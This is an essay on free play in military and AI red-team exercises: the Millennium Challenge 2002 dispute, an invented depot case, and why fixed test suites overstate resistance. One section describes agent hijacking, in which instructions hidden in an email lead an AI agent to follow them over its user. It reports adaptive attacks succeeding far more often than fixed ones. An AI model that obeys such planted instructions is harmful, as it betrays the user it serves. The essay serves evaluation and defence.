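# Free play in red-team exercises and how outsiders can trust the results

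## What a red-team exercise is and who runs it

A red-team exercise is an event in which people or automated systems play an adversary against a plan, a military force, a guarded site, a computer network or an AI system. The organisers want to test how well the plan or system withstands attempts to defeat it, or to give its defenders practice against an opponent who fights back. Armies have run such contests for two centuries. According to the UK government's *Wargaming Handbook*, two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules in the 1820s for playing out manoeuvres as a game, and the chief of the Prussian general staff introduced it to the army after a demonstration in 1824. The name came later from American war games that set a "blue team" against an enemy "red team". CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI testers borrowed the term from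 cybersecurity, where a red team copies the methods of a real attacker.

Most people who act on the result of an exercise did not attend it. A minister or a customer, for example, might read that the defence held. How far they can trust that result depends largely on whether the exercise allowed free play, in which the red team chooses its own actions within rules fixed beforehand, and on what the organisers did during play.

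### Who takes part

An exercise begins with a sponsor, the body that orders and pays for it and will use its result. At NATO's Joint Warfare Centre the sponsor is a headquarters that brings an open question, often one starting "What happens if...?", as the centre's wargaming staff explained in an interview with Kucukaksoy (2023). Control, which many manuals call the white cell, runs the event and may intervene in it. The red team plays the adversary; soldiers also call it the opposing force, or OPFOR. The blue team is whatever the exercise puts under pressure, from a headquarters to a piece of software. When the two sides meet, umpires or an automatic scorer decide what happened, a task known in the trade as adjudication. A typical division of sight and authority looks like this:

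| Role | What it may see | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The design, progress reviews, draft findings | The question, the money, the use of the result |
| Control | Both sides' plans and positions | When to start, pause, stop or change play |
| Red team | Its own side, plus whatever control tells it about the other | How to attack, within the rules |
| Blue team | Its own side, plus whatever it detects | How to defend |
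| Umpires or scorer | The clash in question and the rules | Who won the clash |
| Observers | The unit they accompany | What goes into the record |
| Outside reviewer | The report, sometimes the records behind it | Whether to rely on the result |

Games need special arrangements to keep each side from knowing what the other is doing. The classic Prussian-style game uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires. The Royal Navy's tactical unit for the Atlantic convoys ran games from 1942 to 1945. Players commanding escort ships looked at the board through a screen that restricted their view, and the organisers hid the U-boats' tracks from them.

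Red teams today often know more about the friendly force than a real enemy would. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Simulation Training Guide* (2023), the people playing the enemy study the friendly force's plans before play begins, so that they can anticipate where the two sides will clash. That knowledge can make them harder to beat, but it can also help them attack exactly where the trainers want. The guide also requires the white cell to settle disputes neutrally and to ensure that the event achieves its training objectives. These duties can conflict, because a correct ruling that ends the battle on the first morning may leave several hundred people with nothing to practise.

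The observers' job varies between organisations. In the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *MCWL/FD Experiment Process and Observer/Controller Handbook* (2017), observer/controllers accompany a unit, rule on its firefights, set off planned events and collect the data, but they are "neither tactical advisors nor evaluators". By contrast, the US Army's National Training Center, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force, certifies its observers as "trainers, coaches, and mentors" (NTC, 2018). An observer who has coached a unit then records a performance they helped to produce.

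In both the British handbook and the Marine training guide, a "red team" is primarily a group that challenges a commander's plan and assumptions, while a "red cell" plays the enemy. Computer-security specialists don't make this distinction, and in wider usage the red team is whoever plays the adversary.

### Four forms

In a war game, staffs command forces that exist only on a map, a table or a screen. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a war game needs players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. War games are usually cheap, and they can expose faults that nobody had noticed. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42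 vessels. In the game, only 22 were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

A field exercise puts real troops on real ground against an opposing force. It reveals problems that a table-top game misses, such as vehicles breaking down and tired people misreading maps. But nobody fires to kill, so observers or instruments have to establish who would have been hit.

In the mock attack, which is closer to a real one, people with the skills of burglars or hackers try to get past the defences of a particular building or network. This requires much less adjudication, because the team either reaches the server or doesn't.

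AI red-teaming is the newest form and the least settled. Testers typically learn what a model should refuse to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing their approach until it produces the forbidden output or they run out of time. Another program can also generate the attempts automatically. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that the field had no established best practices. Even the line between red-teaming and elicitation (drawing out a system's strongest performance or failure) was unclear. The roles also overlap. A company that red-teams its own model is sponsor, control and blue team at once, because it orders the test, chooses the testers and the scenarios, owns the system under attack and decides what to do about the findings.

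### Training, experiment and test

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tries out new equipment and tactics, distinguishes training from experiments by what the organisers know in advance. Training aims at proficiency in prescribed tasks, so the organisers already know the outcome they want. An experiment puts something new into the force to see what changes. Whether or not the unit wins its battle, the experiment succeeds if the developers learn from it and fails if the observers gather too little data to settle the question.

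A test has the narrower aim of checking whether something does what its maker or owner claims. The Laboratory's version for equipment, which it calls a limited technical assessment, repeats each function many times and needs no tactical scenario. War games are poorly suited to this kind of testing. NATO Allied Command Transformation regards them as possible parts of a validation process, but never as validation tools by themselves.

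Organisers seldom get to run three separate events. The Laboratory has no force of its own, so it attaches its experiments to scheduled exercises and uses units that are already training. It did this at the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2010, and it also took part in Millennium Challenge 2002, the US experiment that led to the best-known dispute over controllers' interventions. At such an event, the unit's commander wants trained Marines, the Laboratory wants data, and the office that bought a new radio hopes the results will show that it works. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to choose one main objective for a game, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for making them. The UK government still repeats this advice, but acknowledges that either kind of game will provide some of the other's benefit.

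The purpose of an exercise determines what its controllers may reasonably do. Suppose an ambush wipes out a supply convoy on the first morning of a week-long exercise. A trainer revives the convoy because the drivers came to practise a week of deliveries. The National Training Center's procedures (NTC, 2025) include a set of cards for reconstituting damaged and destroyed vehicles. An experimenter studying a new fuel truck may also revive the convoy, after noting the loss, since trucks that stand idle all week yield no data on fuel. A tester who wanted to know whether convoys can get through already has an answer, and anything after the revival is another trial under new conditions.

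Restraints on the red team follow the same logic. In the Laboratory's experiments, control works from a prepared list of injects, events that it introduces to push play "onto a desired path". It also directs the opposing force so that the enemy's actions support the experiment, while the force under study keeps as much tactical freedom as possible. This is a sensible way to learn how an infantry company uses a new intelligence cell, because the enemy has to do something for the cell to find, but a poor way to learn whether the company would win. Some trainers dislike such restraint even in training, and complain in undated U.S. Army briefing slides that the rules of the Army's training centres hold the opposing force back to "give Blue a chance to train".

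### One exercise from planning to report

An invented case is small enough to follow from beginning to end. A brigade has bought a sensor fence for its fuel depot. The commander orders a three-night exercise in which a guard company defends the depot against twelve soldiers from another regiment, with two attacks each night. The guards will get practice, the staff will learn how to use the fence, and the commander will tell the ministry whether the depot is secure. Somebody can steer the result, on purpose or by accident, at each of these points:

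1. The commander frames the question as "How much warning does the fence give?" Nobody asks about an attacker who avoids the fence altogether.

2. Control sets the scope, meaning the targets, methods and times open to the red team. It closes the river side because boats are dangerous at night. The reason is a good one, and the river may still be the easiest way in.

3. The brigade picks the attackers. Twelve infantrymen with four days to prepare are a different enemy from specialists with a month. Under the Marine training guide, the commander of the unit in training may choose who plays the enemy.

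4. Control decides what each side knows. The guards learn which three nights to expect trouble, and the red team gets a map that omits the sensors.

5. The list of injects includes a report at two in the morning of a suspicious truck at the east gate. Depending on when the red team moves, that report either draws the guards away or wakes the whole company in time.

6. In the first attack the red team cuts the fence's power cable and reaches the tanks in eleven minutes. Control restores the power, forbids further cable-cutting and sends the attackers back to the start, so that the guards can practise with a working fence.

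7. During the fourth attack two intruders run into a patrol in the dark, and both sides claim the first shot. The umpire rules for the patrol, which ends the attack.

8. The observers' forms have a box for the time of each alarm and none for the state of the cable. The Laboratory's rule for its own observers is blunt: "If it is not documented, it didn't happen."

9. Control decides when to stop and whether to run anything again. Sponsors can press hard here. The UK government tells of the head of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, who commissioned a game about a merger he favoured and disliked its answer. His staff replayed it several times with different assumptions. The answer stayed the same and he eventually accepted it, but a more pliable staff could have gone on until some assumption rescued the merger.

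10. The staff choose what to count. They reclassify the first attack as a rehearsal, which leaves five, and the guards stopped four of those.

11. The commander reads the draft. Early sight of this kind is ordinary practice. Under the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, the commissioner of a British defence war game approves its design and its plan for collecting data, then receives the preliminary findings "for validation and feedback" before the final report. The Hub adds checks on quality and bias at every stage, and a sponsor's reading can catch honest errors. At the depot it also removes a paragraph about the power cable, on the ground that engineers are already dealing with it.

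The ministry then reads that the guards stopped four of five attacks, a success rate of 80 per cent. Counting the first attack as well would lower the rate to 67 per cent. If the disputed clash had also gone the other way and that attack had reached the tanks, the rate would be 50 per cent. Neither correction shows that the red team won the only attack in which it was free to cut the cable, which is what a real intruder would most like to know. Nobody had to lie to produce the 80 per cent figure, and most of the decisions behind it had a respectable reason.

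### What the outside reviewer sees

An outside reviewer has no part in running the exercise but must judge whether to rely on its result. The reviewer starts from the ministry's copy of the report and often cannot watch the play. NTC strictly limits access to its training area during exercises to keep them realistic and undisturbed. AI companies tend to keep the details of their tests private, and CSET considers some of their reasons understandable: the data may be proprietary, and describing how a company looks for vulnerabilities raises security problems.

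Interviewing participants afterwards is of limited help. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has learned to collect data while an experiment is running, because participants' memories are selective and often biased for or against what is being tested. A reviewer therefore depends on what someone chose to write down at the time.

A red team's successes are also stronger evidence than its failures. CSET writes that red-teaming an AI model can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The one successful attack that the ministry concedes in its report shows that there was a way through to the tanks. The four failed attacks show only that twelve particular soldiers did not get through under that week's restrictions. To conclude more, the reviewer would have to know what the red team was forbidden to try and what exercise control changed after play began.

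## What free play means and which limits it can bear

In the invented fuel depot exercise, control closed the river before play began and banned cable-cutting after it had worked. Both decisions took an option away from the attackers, but only the ban was a response to who was winning. The concept of free play is largely meant to distinguish between these two kinds of limits. Practitioners use the term loosely. General William Kernan, whose command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, later regretted using it, yet *Free Play Training* (Brusch and Hotvet, 2012), by two Marine captains, still cited that experiment as evidence of what free play can do.

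An exercise is free play if it meets three conditions:

1. The red team chooses its own actions. Control may give it a task, such as reaching the fuel tanks, but leaves it to decide when, where and how.
2. Control fixes the rules before play begins, and the rules bind both sides. Nobody, including control, may suspend one because it has become inconvenient.
3. Nobody guarantees an outcome. The result follows from what the two sides do, and either can lose.

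In free play, making the result depend on the players' actions matters as much as not guaranteeing it in advance. According to an article on Marine training in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020), unit commanders sometimes assign victory at random in exercises that pit one force against another. Nobody can know such a result beforehand, but it doesn't depend on who fought better.

An exercise can also have fixed rules for both sides and still guarantee part of the outcome. The National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2023) include rules for rotations that train a whole division, with some troops on the ground and others in a computer simulation. During designated phases, neither the visiting unit's artillery nor the opposing force's can reduce the other side below 50 per cent of its strength. Control may also decide the result of a simulated artillery duel in advance if the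 scenario requires it. A report that the visitors kept half their strength under shellfire would therefore only restate the rule, though who takes the next ridge may still be undecided. Because the same exercise can be free play for one claim and scripted for another, a reviewer has to check whether the rules left open the particular claim in the report.

### What free play is often confused with

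Free play can have limits. Chess rules strictly limit how every piece moves, and players still choose their own moves. A limit on an exercise narrows what the result can show, but the contest within that limit can be entirely genuine.

Realism is also separate from free play. Captain Michael Hanson, who taught infantry at the Marine Corps' desert training centre at Twentynine Palms, California, described its main exercise in *Lessons from Force-on-Force* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2021). Most of the training used live ammunition, which he considers far more realistic than anything else. But the targets neither moved nor shot back, so a unit could spend half an hour adjusting its artillery onto a tank hulk that a real crew would have driven away. The trainers also fixed the ending by refusing to count a target as destroyed until the unit had combined mortars, artillery, aircraft and an advance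 on the ground. Marines nicknamed the indestructible target the "Titanium BMP", after a Soviet-designed infantry carrier. At the other extreme, Brusch and Hotvet argue that a free-play opponent need not resemble any particular enemy, as long as it's trying to win.

Surprise does not make an exercise free. An unannounced fire alarm tests whether people react without warning, but it involves no opponent who makes choices. Free play can also be scheduled. The Basic School, the Marine Corps' school for new lieutenants, holds a week of it at the end of its six-month course. Staff split each student company in two, give the halves opposing tasks and let them fight across most of the training land at Quantico, Virginia. Casualties stay out until the situation is over.

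Injects are harder to classify. The National Training Center defines its list of them as "pre-scripted events intended to guide an exercise toward specific outcomes", and each entry must state a trigger and a desired outcome. Some injects don't limit free play, such as a sandstorm scheduled for Tuesday afternoon, which happens regardless of who is ahead and leaves both sides free to respond as they like. But another inject might give the blue team a tip about the red team's position whenever the attackers come within a mile of headquarters. Although control wrote it in advance, red's success triggers it, and the tip takes that success away. A reviewer therefore needs to see the triggers as well as the events.

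The Basic School doesn't use an event list. Its staff prepare phases and alternative branches, then assign a new task when one side wins decisively or can't continue. Brusch and Hotvet don't mind whether the students complete two tasks or six. They describe the exercise as free for the students but not necessarily for the staff, who still shape the situation and must accept that the students may outthink it. A staff member acts as company commander on each side, which deserves a reviewer's attention because it gives the organisers a way to influence both plans.

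### Hard cases

Suppose the red team may attack only between six in the morning and noon because its helicopters have other work after that. This is still free play if control sets the window beforehand and the attackers choose their moment within it. They do lose the option of waiting, which can be powerful. Hanson reports that in a 2018 trial at Twentynine Palms, commanders kept all their Marines on guard through the first day against attacks that never came, then had to fight the rest of the exercise with exhausted troops. A blue team that knows about the noon deadline can sleep all afternoon. Trainers at the Combat Maneuver Training Center (CMTC), which served the US Army in Europe, objected to such limits altogether. In CMTC's *OPFOR Conference Outbrief*, a set of slides from about 2002, they asked for rules that imposed no time restrictions on the opposing force. Free play doesn't require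 rules that strict. A fixed window is acceptable if the finding states it, so that the sponsor claims success only against morning attacks. It would not be acceptable for control to move the deadline forward during an attack.

Banning a weapon outright is easier to reconcile with free play than making it available on request. If control forbids radio jamming before play, the red team can plan around the ban. In the National Training Center's division rotations, by contrast, the opposing force may ask to jam radios or satellite navigation, and control checks each request against the training objectives before it agrees. Control can see who is winning each time it decides. A ban can still make the result useless for the sponsor's purpose. If a real attacker would begin by jamming the radios, the sponsor learns little about that attacker from a freely fought contest without jamming.

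Rules that bind both sides need not give both sides the same powers. For example, a rule might let only the blue team attack at night because it has night-vision equipment and the enemy it expects to meet has none. The red team can still choose how to defend after dark and where to strike by day, and it can still win. An exercise may be free play without being an even match, as when twelve raiders who can choose their own tactics face a battalion. TRADOC's *Simulating the Operational Environment*, slides from the Army's training command, treats these as separate matters, criticizing directors whose constraints allowed neither free play nor an even chance to win.

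The reviewer should still find out where the night rule came from. If the real enemy does have night sights, the rule spared the defenders from night attacks, and their victory is evidence only about enemies that don't attack at night. One-sided rules can also combine to decide the result. If the red team may not attack at night and cannot cross the open ground in daylight, control has guaranteed that the defence will hold, even though every rule was written down beforehand.

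A red team told to copy a known enemy's doctrine can meet all three conditions if the doctrine describes how the enemy tends to fight without scripting each move. The U.S. Army's manual FM 100-61, written for soldiers who play the enemy, sets parameters for their actions but describes an opponent that thinks and does not follow rigid templates. It warns commanders against treating it as a "rulebook" that limits the opposing force. In the Marine Corps Gazette (2019), Major Paul Croom, a Marine intelligence officer, compares this kind of role-playing to the way leading American women's college basketball teams practise against men. The men study film of the next opponent and adopt its style, but decide for themselves when to pass and shoot.

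The difficulty comes when the red team spots a winning move that isn't in the enemy's manuals. Control may forbid it on the ground that this enemy would never do it. Control may be right, but it is then judging how a foreign general thinks, at a moment when its ruling saves the blue team. It would be better to settle before play who may rule a move out of character, and on what evidence. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory avoided the problem in a 2016 experiment called MIX-16. As Croom recounts, its opposing force modelled itself on no single country, studied the American unit it was to face and organised itself to exploit that unit's gaps. This made the result less specific, since it concerned a capable enemy of a certain kind and not any named one.

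The National Training Center's division rotations don't meet even a generous definition of free play, because the staff cell that directs the opposing force "may not deviate from pre-approved actions" unless the exercise director or a representative consents. The Marine reserve colonel Cancian (2002), in *What Are We Afraid Of?*, held up the same centre as the classic example of opposed exercises, with an opposing force that was free to win and usually did. The two accounts are compatible because Cancian was describing brigades that fought on the ground, two decades before the centre issued these division rules, and directors who mix live troops with simulated ones have more to coordinate. An outsider can't infer free play in a particular rotation from a training centre's reputation and has to see that rotation's rules.

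### The argument for free play

*Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine on war, separates drills from exercises. In a drill, a gun crew repeats the same task without variation until it is fast. Exercises are for practicing tactics, which requires an opponent with a will of its own. *Warfighting* argues that "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war."

Cancian quoted that line against his own service. The typical Marine exercise, he wrote, pitted units against aggressors who had instructions about when to resist and when to fall back, which made them training aids. His concern was training, but his reasoning also applies to anyone who has to judge a reported success:

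1. The sponsor claims that the plan will work against an adversary who adapts to it.
2. A scripted red team does not adapt.
3. A plan's performance against an opponent who does not adapt is a poor guide to its performance against one who does.
4. A success against a scripted red team therefore gives the sponsor's claim little support.

Advocates seldom spell out the third step, but the argument fails without it. If plans did about equally well against scripted and free-playing opponents, scripts would be a cheap and adequate substitute for free play.

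Some people would object to requiring free play, because many exercises support claims that have nothing to do with an adapting enemy. A battalion may need to show that it can evacuate its wounded, or a headquarters that it can handle a flood of reports. An early red-team victory can also prevent the unit from reaching later training objectives. Cancian accepts this argument for the Marines' largest headquarters exercises, which involve hundreds of people and must follow a plan to cover all the training objectives. Brusch and Hotvet think it misguided to expect free play to teach basic battle drills. These are good reasons to script an exercise, but the sponsor may then claim only that the unit performed its tasks, not that it would have won.

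A clever script could include adaptation, so the second step is not quite true by definition. Brusch and Hotvet note that the coordinator who directs the aggressors in ordinary Marine exercises knows everything the training unit is planning. Someone with that knowledge could script a devastating counter-attack. To keep it devastating, though, the writer would have to foresee the blue team's response and the red team's answer to it. According to Croom, the writing often falls to understaffed intelligence sections, which often produce a script that takes the unit to victory however badly it performs.

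Freedom doesn't ensure that a red team will adapt, either. Croom writes that units are reluctant to give up their best people when a headquarters asks to borrow some to play the enemy. A red team made up of whoever was available may attack the front gate every night, even if it is free to vary its attacks.

The most practical objection to free play is that it takes more money, people and time than a scripted exercise. Even the weak support a scripted exercise provides may be worth having if it takes few resources to get. A plan that fails against a passive enemy has little hope against an active one, so a scripted exercise can screen out bad plans. In contrast, MIX-16, a free-play exercise, used 225 role players just to stand in for the local population. Cancian identifies money and training hours as the obstacles, though he gives no figure for either. He suggests a cheaper, less time-consuming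 alternative in which a few commanders and key staff fight a free opponent in a computer simulation while their units do other work. This preserves free play for the commanders' decisions but provides no evidence about whether tired people and real vehicles could carry them out.

Cancian's evidence for the third step is suggestive. US Navy pilots shot down six to eight enemy aircraft for each loss in Korea, but barely two over Vietnam. The Navy then set up its "Top Gun" school, where crews fought opponents who did their best to win, and the ratio rose to twelve. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the school's contribution from changes in aircraft, missiles and enemy pilots. Cancian also describes the final exercise at the Marines' Amphibious Warfare School in 1982, when an unconstrained opposing force crushed the Marine side three times. Nobody ran the same officers and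 plans against a scripted enemy for comparison.

His essay does give outsiders a test. Marines at Quantico tried many kinds of exercise in the 1980s, from completely scripted to completely free, and found that the best sign of real free play was whether the Marine side ever lost. Many exercises were called free play, but the Marines always won them. The test needs a series of results and works best when the sides are reasonably matched. A blue team that would win seven free contests in ten has only about a 3 per cent chance of winning ten in a row, so a run that long is suspicious. For a team that would win nine in ten, the chance is about 35 per cent, so the same run is only weak evidence that play wasn't free.

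### The Marine Corps puts the doctrine into practice

*Warfighting* had included its sentence about free play since 1997, but Cancian complained in 2002 that the Marines had never carried out a commandant's order to train that way. The service made a larger change in 2018. *New Force-on-Force 'Free-Play' Training Will Teach Marines to Think on Their Feet* (Harkins, 2018) reports that General Robert Neller, then commandant, wrote to senior leaders telling them to move beyond scripted live-fire manoeuvres. Live-fire training would continue, balanced by contests between two groups of Marines.

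In the spring 2018 trial at Twentynine Palms, two battalions fought a third that played the enemy, all with blank ammunition. Neller then ordered a five-day contest at the end of the main exercise, starting in autumn 2019. This sensibly addressed the worry about unmet objectives, because units completed their required tasks first and fought freely afterwards.

Hanson's account of the trial and the three build-up exercises in 2019 describes many mistakes that a stationary target could not have exploited. One rifle company parked its armoured vehicles close together three times, and enemy artillery destroyed the company each time. In another exercise, the defenders of a mock town wandered the streets of one district. The attackers spotted them from the air, changed their plan and took them completely by surprise by entering through a different district. British Royal Marines pushed the barrels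 of their howitzers through windows, wheeled the guns out only to fire, and built dummies from hardware-store supplies. The Americans still had not found and destroyed all the real guns when the exercise ended.

Hanson worked for the group that ran these events, so he was not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to invent failures by his own service. His examples also illustrate the third step of the argument, since both the parked company and the wandering defenders would have looked competent against an enemy who stayed where the trainers had put him.

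A contest between two live forces is not necessarily free play, because the organisers can still script the losing side or pick the winner. The 2020 Gazette article gives the Twentynine Palms event as a well-known example of such contests and says they are rarely true free play.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AI systems

AI testers can attack the same model twice under nearly identical conditions, once following a script and once choosing their own attacks. Armies can rarely repeat a battle this closely.

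A common way to test an AI system's defences is to run a fixed set of attacks against it and count how many succeed. The attacks are like a script, chosen before anyone has tried them on this particular defence. An adaptive attacker studies how the system responds and changes the next attempt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the two approaches in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It tested how well an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, resists hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes.

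The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced many times. The strongest attack in a public test suite succeeded against the agent only 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using one sample of office tasks. They measured success on other tasks that they had held back, so the attacks could not simply exploit quirks of the tasks used for scoring. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

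A buyer who saw only the 11 per cent figure would have badly misjudged the risk. The comparison is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, at least for this model and this kind of attack. It does not isolate adaptation perfectly, because skilled specialists also put fresh effort into the new attacks, and the size of an attacker's budget also affects results. However, real attacks usually combine skill, effort and adaptation.

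*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar gap. Its attackers adapted to twelve recent defences and defeated them, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against most. The majority of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Fixed sets remain useful because they cost little to run, test every model the same way, and can be rerun after each change to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. But they cannot support a claim that a system will withstand people who are trying to defeat it. An open competition comes closer to supporting that claim. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, although the number of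 successes varied sharply.

The competition also exposed a weakness of fixed sets of attacks. When the analysts tried the winning attacks on other models, those that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. A tester who runs attacks that worked on last year's weaker model against this year's stronger one should therefore expect a reassuring score, even if an attacker who had studied the new model could break it.

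## When controllers intervene: resets, restrictions and scripted endings

At the invented fuel depot, control banned cable-cutting as soon as it had worked and sent the attackers back to the start. Controllers have several other ways to change an exercise once it is under way, and each removes something different from the result:

| Intervention | How it might look at the depot | What the result can no longer show |
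|---|---|---|
| New restriction | Control bans a method after it has worked | How the depot stands up to that method |
| Reset | Control repairs the fence and starts again | What would have followed the first success |
| Overruling | Control declares the tanks intact although the attackers reached them | Who won that clash |
| Direction | Control tells the attackers which path to take | Whether the guards can stop attackers who choose their own |
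| Tip-off | Control tells the guards where the attackers are | Whether the fence gives warning |
| Scripted ending | Control has the last attackers surrender | Who would have won |

Control used all six in Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command, under General Kernan, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August. It cost $250 million, involved about 13,500 people, and combined live troops at nine sites with 42 linked computer simulations. The scenario was a war in 2007 against a rogue general who held the south of a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the general with a red team of 90. The blue headquarters had 350 people under Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell.

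The command wanted to test a way of fighting that it called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, states the hypothesis in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. A permanent joint headquarters would use a new intelligence method, operational net assessment, to study the enemy as a system of connected parts. It would then plan "effects-based operations", which target the enemy's will and cohesion more than his troops and tanks. With these advantages, the American force of 2007 could quickly defeat a "determined" enemy. Because the hypothesis specifies a determined enemy, testing it requires letting the opposing force fight with determination.

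### The precedent: Unified Vision 2001

Van Riper had played a red commander for the same command in May 2001, in an experiment called Unified Vision. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved in the 2002 event. It reports that at a crucial point in Unified Vision, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The blue commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them. The command later told Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations.

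A game about future equipment has to assume how that equipment will perform. But once controllers assume that blue can find hidden missiles, the destruction of those missiles is no longer evidence that blue can find them. A member of Congress could have known this only if the command's report had listed the assumption next to the result.

Van Riper complained, and was promised that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan said publicly that the opposing force had "the ability to win here". He had also described the event beforehand as an experiment and said he expected some of the things being tested to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. When he later insisted that it was an experiment, he was therefore repeating an earlier description rather than inventing an excuse,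 but outsiders would have found that description hard to reconcile with his statement that the opposing force could win.

### The fleet goes down and comes back

The fullest account of what followed is Van Riper's own, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He dated it 12 August, three days before the event ended, and classified it secret. It lists each limit on red and grades how far it would distort an assessment of the concepts, from "minor" to "very significant". Zenko notes that Van Riper had doubted the concepts before play began, so he was not a neutral witness. But he quotes control's messages with dates and times, and he often grades a limit as harmless.

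The first item on his list dates from before the first day of play. Blue's ships sailed into the Gulf during the seventeen days between the last preparatory event and the start of play. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire missiles at them from unidentified merchant ships. Control refused to allow this because blue could not revise its orders during that time. The refusal protected the ships on their way in, which also meant they were within red's reach when play began.

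Blue then issued an ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. On 26 July red rehearsed a massed air attack over its own territory, using about two-thirds of the aircraft it would need, and saw no reaction. When a second group of amphibious ships passed through the straits early the next morning, Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and rammed the fleet with speedboats packed with explosives. He told Zenko it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

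Accounts differ on how many ships were sunk. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier, as does Jones in the 2024 Washington Post article *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. An OODA Loop post taken from the newsletter Inside the Pentagon instead describes a strike on a fleet of 16 warships and amphibious vessels. The lower figure may leave out support vessels, since the damage table in Van Riper's report also includes supply ships, but this is a guess. The total is illegible in the released copy of his report.

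The disagreement between red's expert and control was much larger. The expert was a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships, who had commanded a group that trains crews in damage control. He assessed the hits ship by ship. A fault in the linked simulations, discovered afterwards, had stopped blue's missiles from shooting down any missile launched from the air. He removed every air-launched hit and found that this saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam. Control ruled that four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, control had "re-engineered" this figure from the smallest number of ships that blue needed to continue.

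If he is right about that, control should have decided how many ships were lost separately from how many the event needed. It could have recorded the expert's losses and then returned the ships to play, or it could have disputed the expert's judgment missile by missile. Instead, it worked backwards from the fleet it needed and recorded a scheduling decision as a result of the battle.

The schedule mattered because real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California, and off San Diego, to carry out landings by air and sea in step with the simulation. The landings made no sense without a fleet, so Kernan ordered the ships refloated. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," he told Zenko, using the military term for a landing against opposition.

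### Control takes over the red team

From the start, control barred red from beginning any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because blue lacked the staff to run its side of the simulation around the clock. On the afternoon of 28 July, control replaced this restriction with more detailed rules that held red's ships in place and forbade submarine attacks. Less than eleven hours later, it changed the rules again to let both sides reposition, but the rule for land combat was that "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may."

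A shortage of blue staff is a good reason for a truce at night, but not for a rule that lets only blue attack. Zenko describes a simpler arrangement in which neither side could attack at night, but this doesn't match the wording of the final version. Van Riper thought the changes did little damage to the assessment beyond distracting his staff for two days. He wanted analysts to disregard whatever happened at night.

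He reserved his strongest grade for what came later on 29 July. The exercise director began bypassing the red commander and sending operational instructions to red's chief of staff. Control explained that blue had "not set conditions" for the landings, so red's forces in the simulation had to move to match the live event. A message at 4.10 that afternoon set out a two-phase plan for the night. Red's air-defence units would first switch on their radars, which makes them easy to find, and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If enough units survived to matter, control would then switch them off. In a second message that evening, control said it was adjusting troop numbers at one landing objective to fix the ratio between the two sides.

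Control also forbade red to shoot at the aircraft carrying the landing force. Van Riper protested to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to obey the chief of staff. Six days into the event, he stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. He wrote that from that point blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy.

On the same day, Van Riper had announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if blue invaded the mainland on the 30th. The exercise director refused to allow it because it did not fit the persona of the rogue general. Van Riper objected that the persona he had worked from was clearly willing to use chemical weapons in exactly that situation. When red's acting commander asked again on 1 August, control said this time that blue's response would involve secrets classified above the level of the event. Two days later,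 blue's senior mentor, a retired officer in the same advisory role as Van Riper, took control of where red kept the weapons.

The remaining interventions decided outcomes directly. On 5 August blue's planners found that they couldn't assemble enough strength to take all four disputed islands. Control told red to write a surrender of two of them, so that blue would have to attack only the other two. Van Riper listed three possible explanations for the shortfall. The exercise's planners might have made red too strong from the outset, or the new intelligence method might have failed to show blue where to concentrate. The third explanation, which would count against red, was that the simulation might have left red with troops that it should have lost.

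Blue was also hunting the rogue general. Red placed him in the simulation on 1 August, and blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August a script gave his location each day, until he died on the 9th in a special-forces raid that the controllers had planned. Van Riper concluded that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July". He judged that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise that might have helped it improve some procedures.

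### Kernan's reply

Kernan answered these criticisms at the Pentagon on 17 September 2002. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), contains a better defence than people usually credit him with when they tell the story of the refloated fleet.

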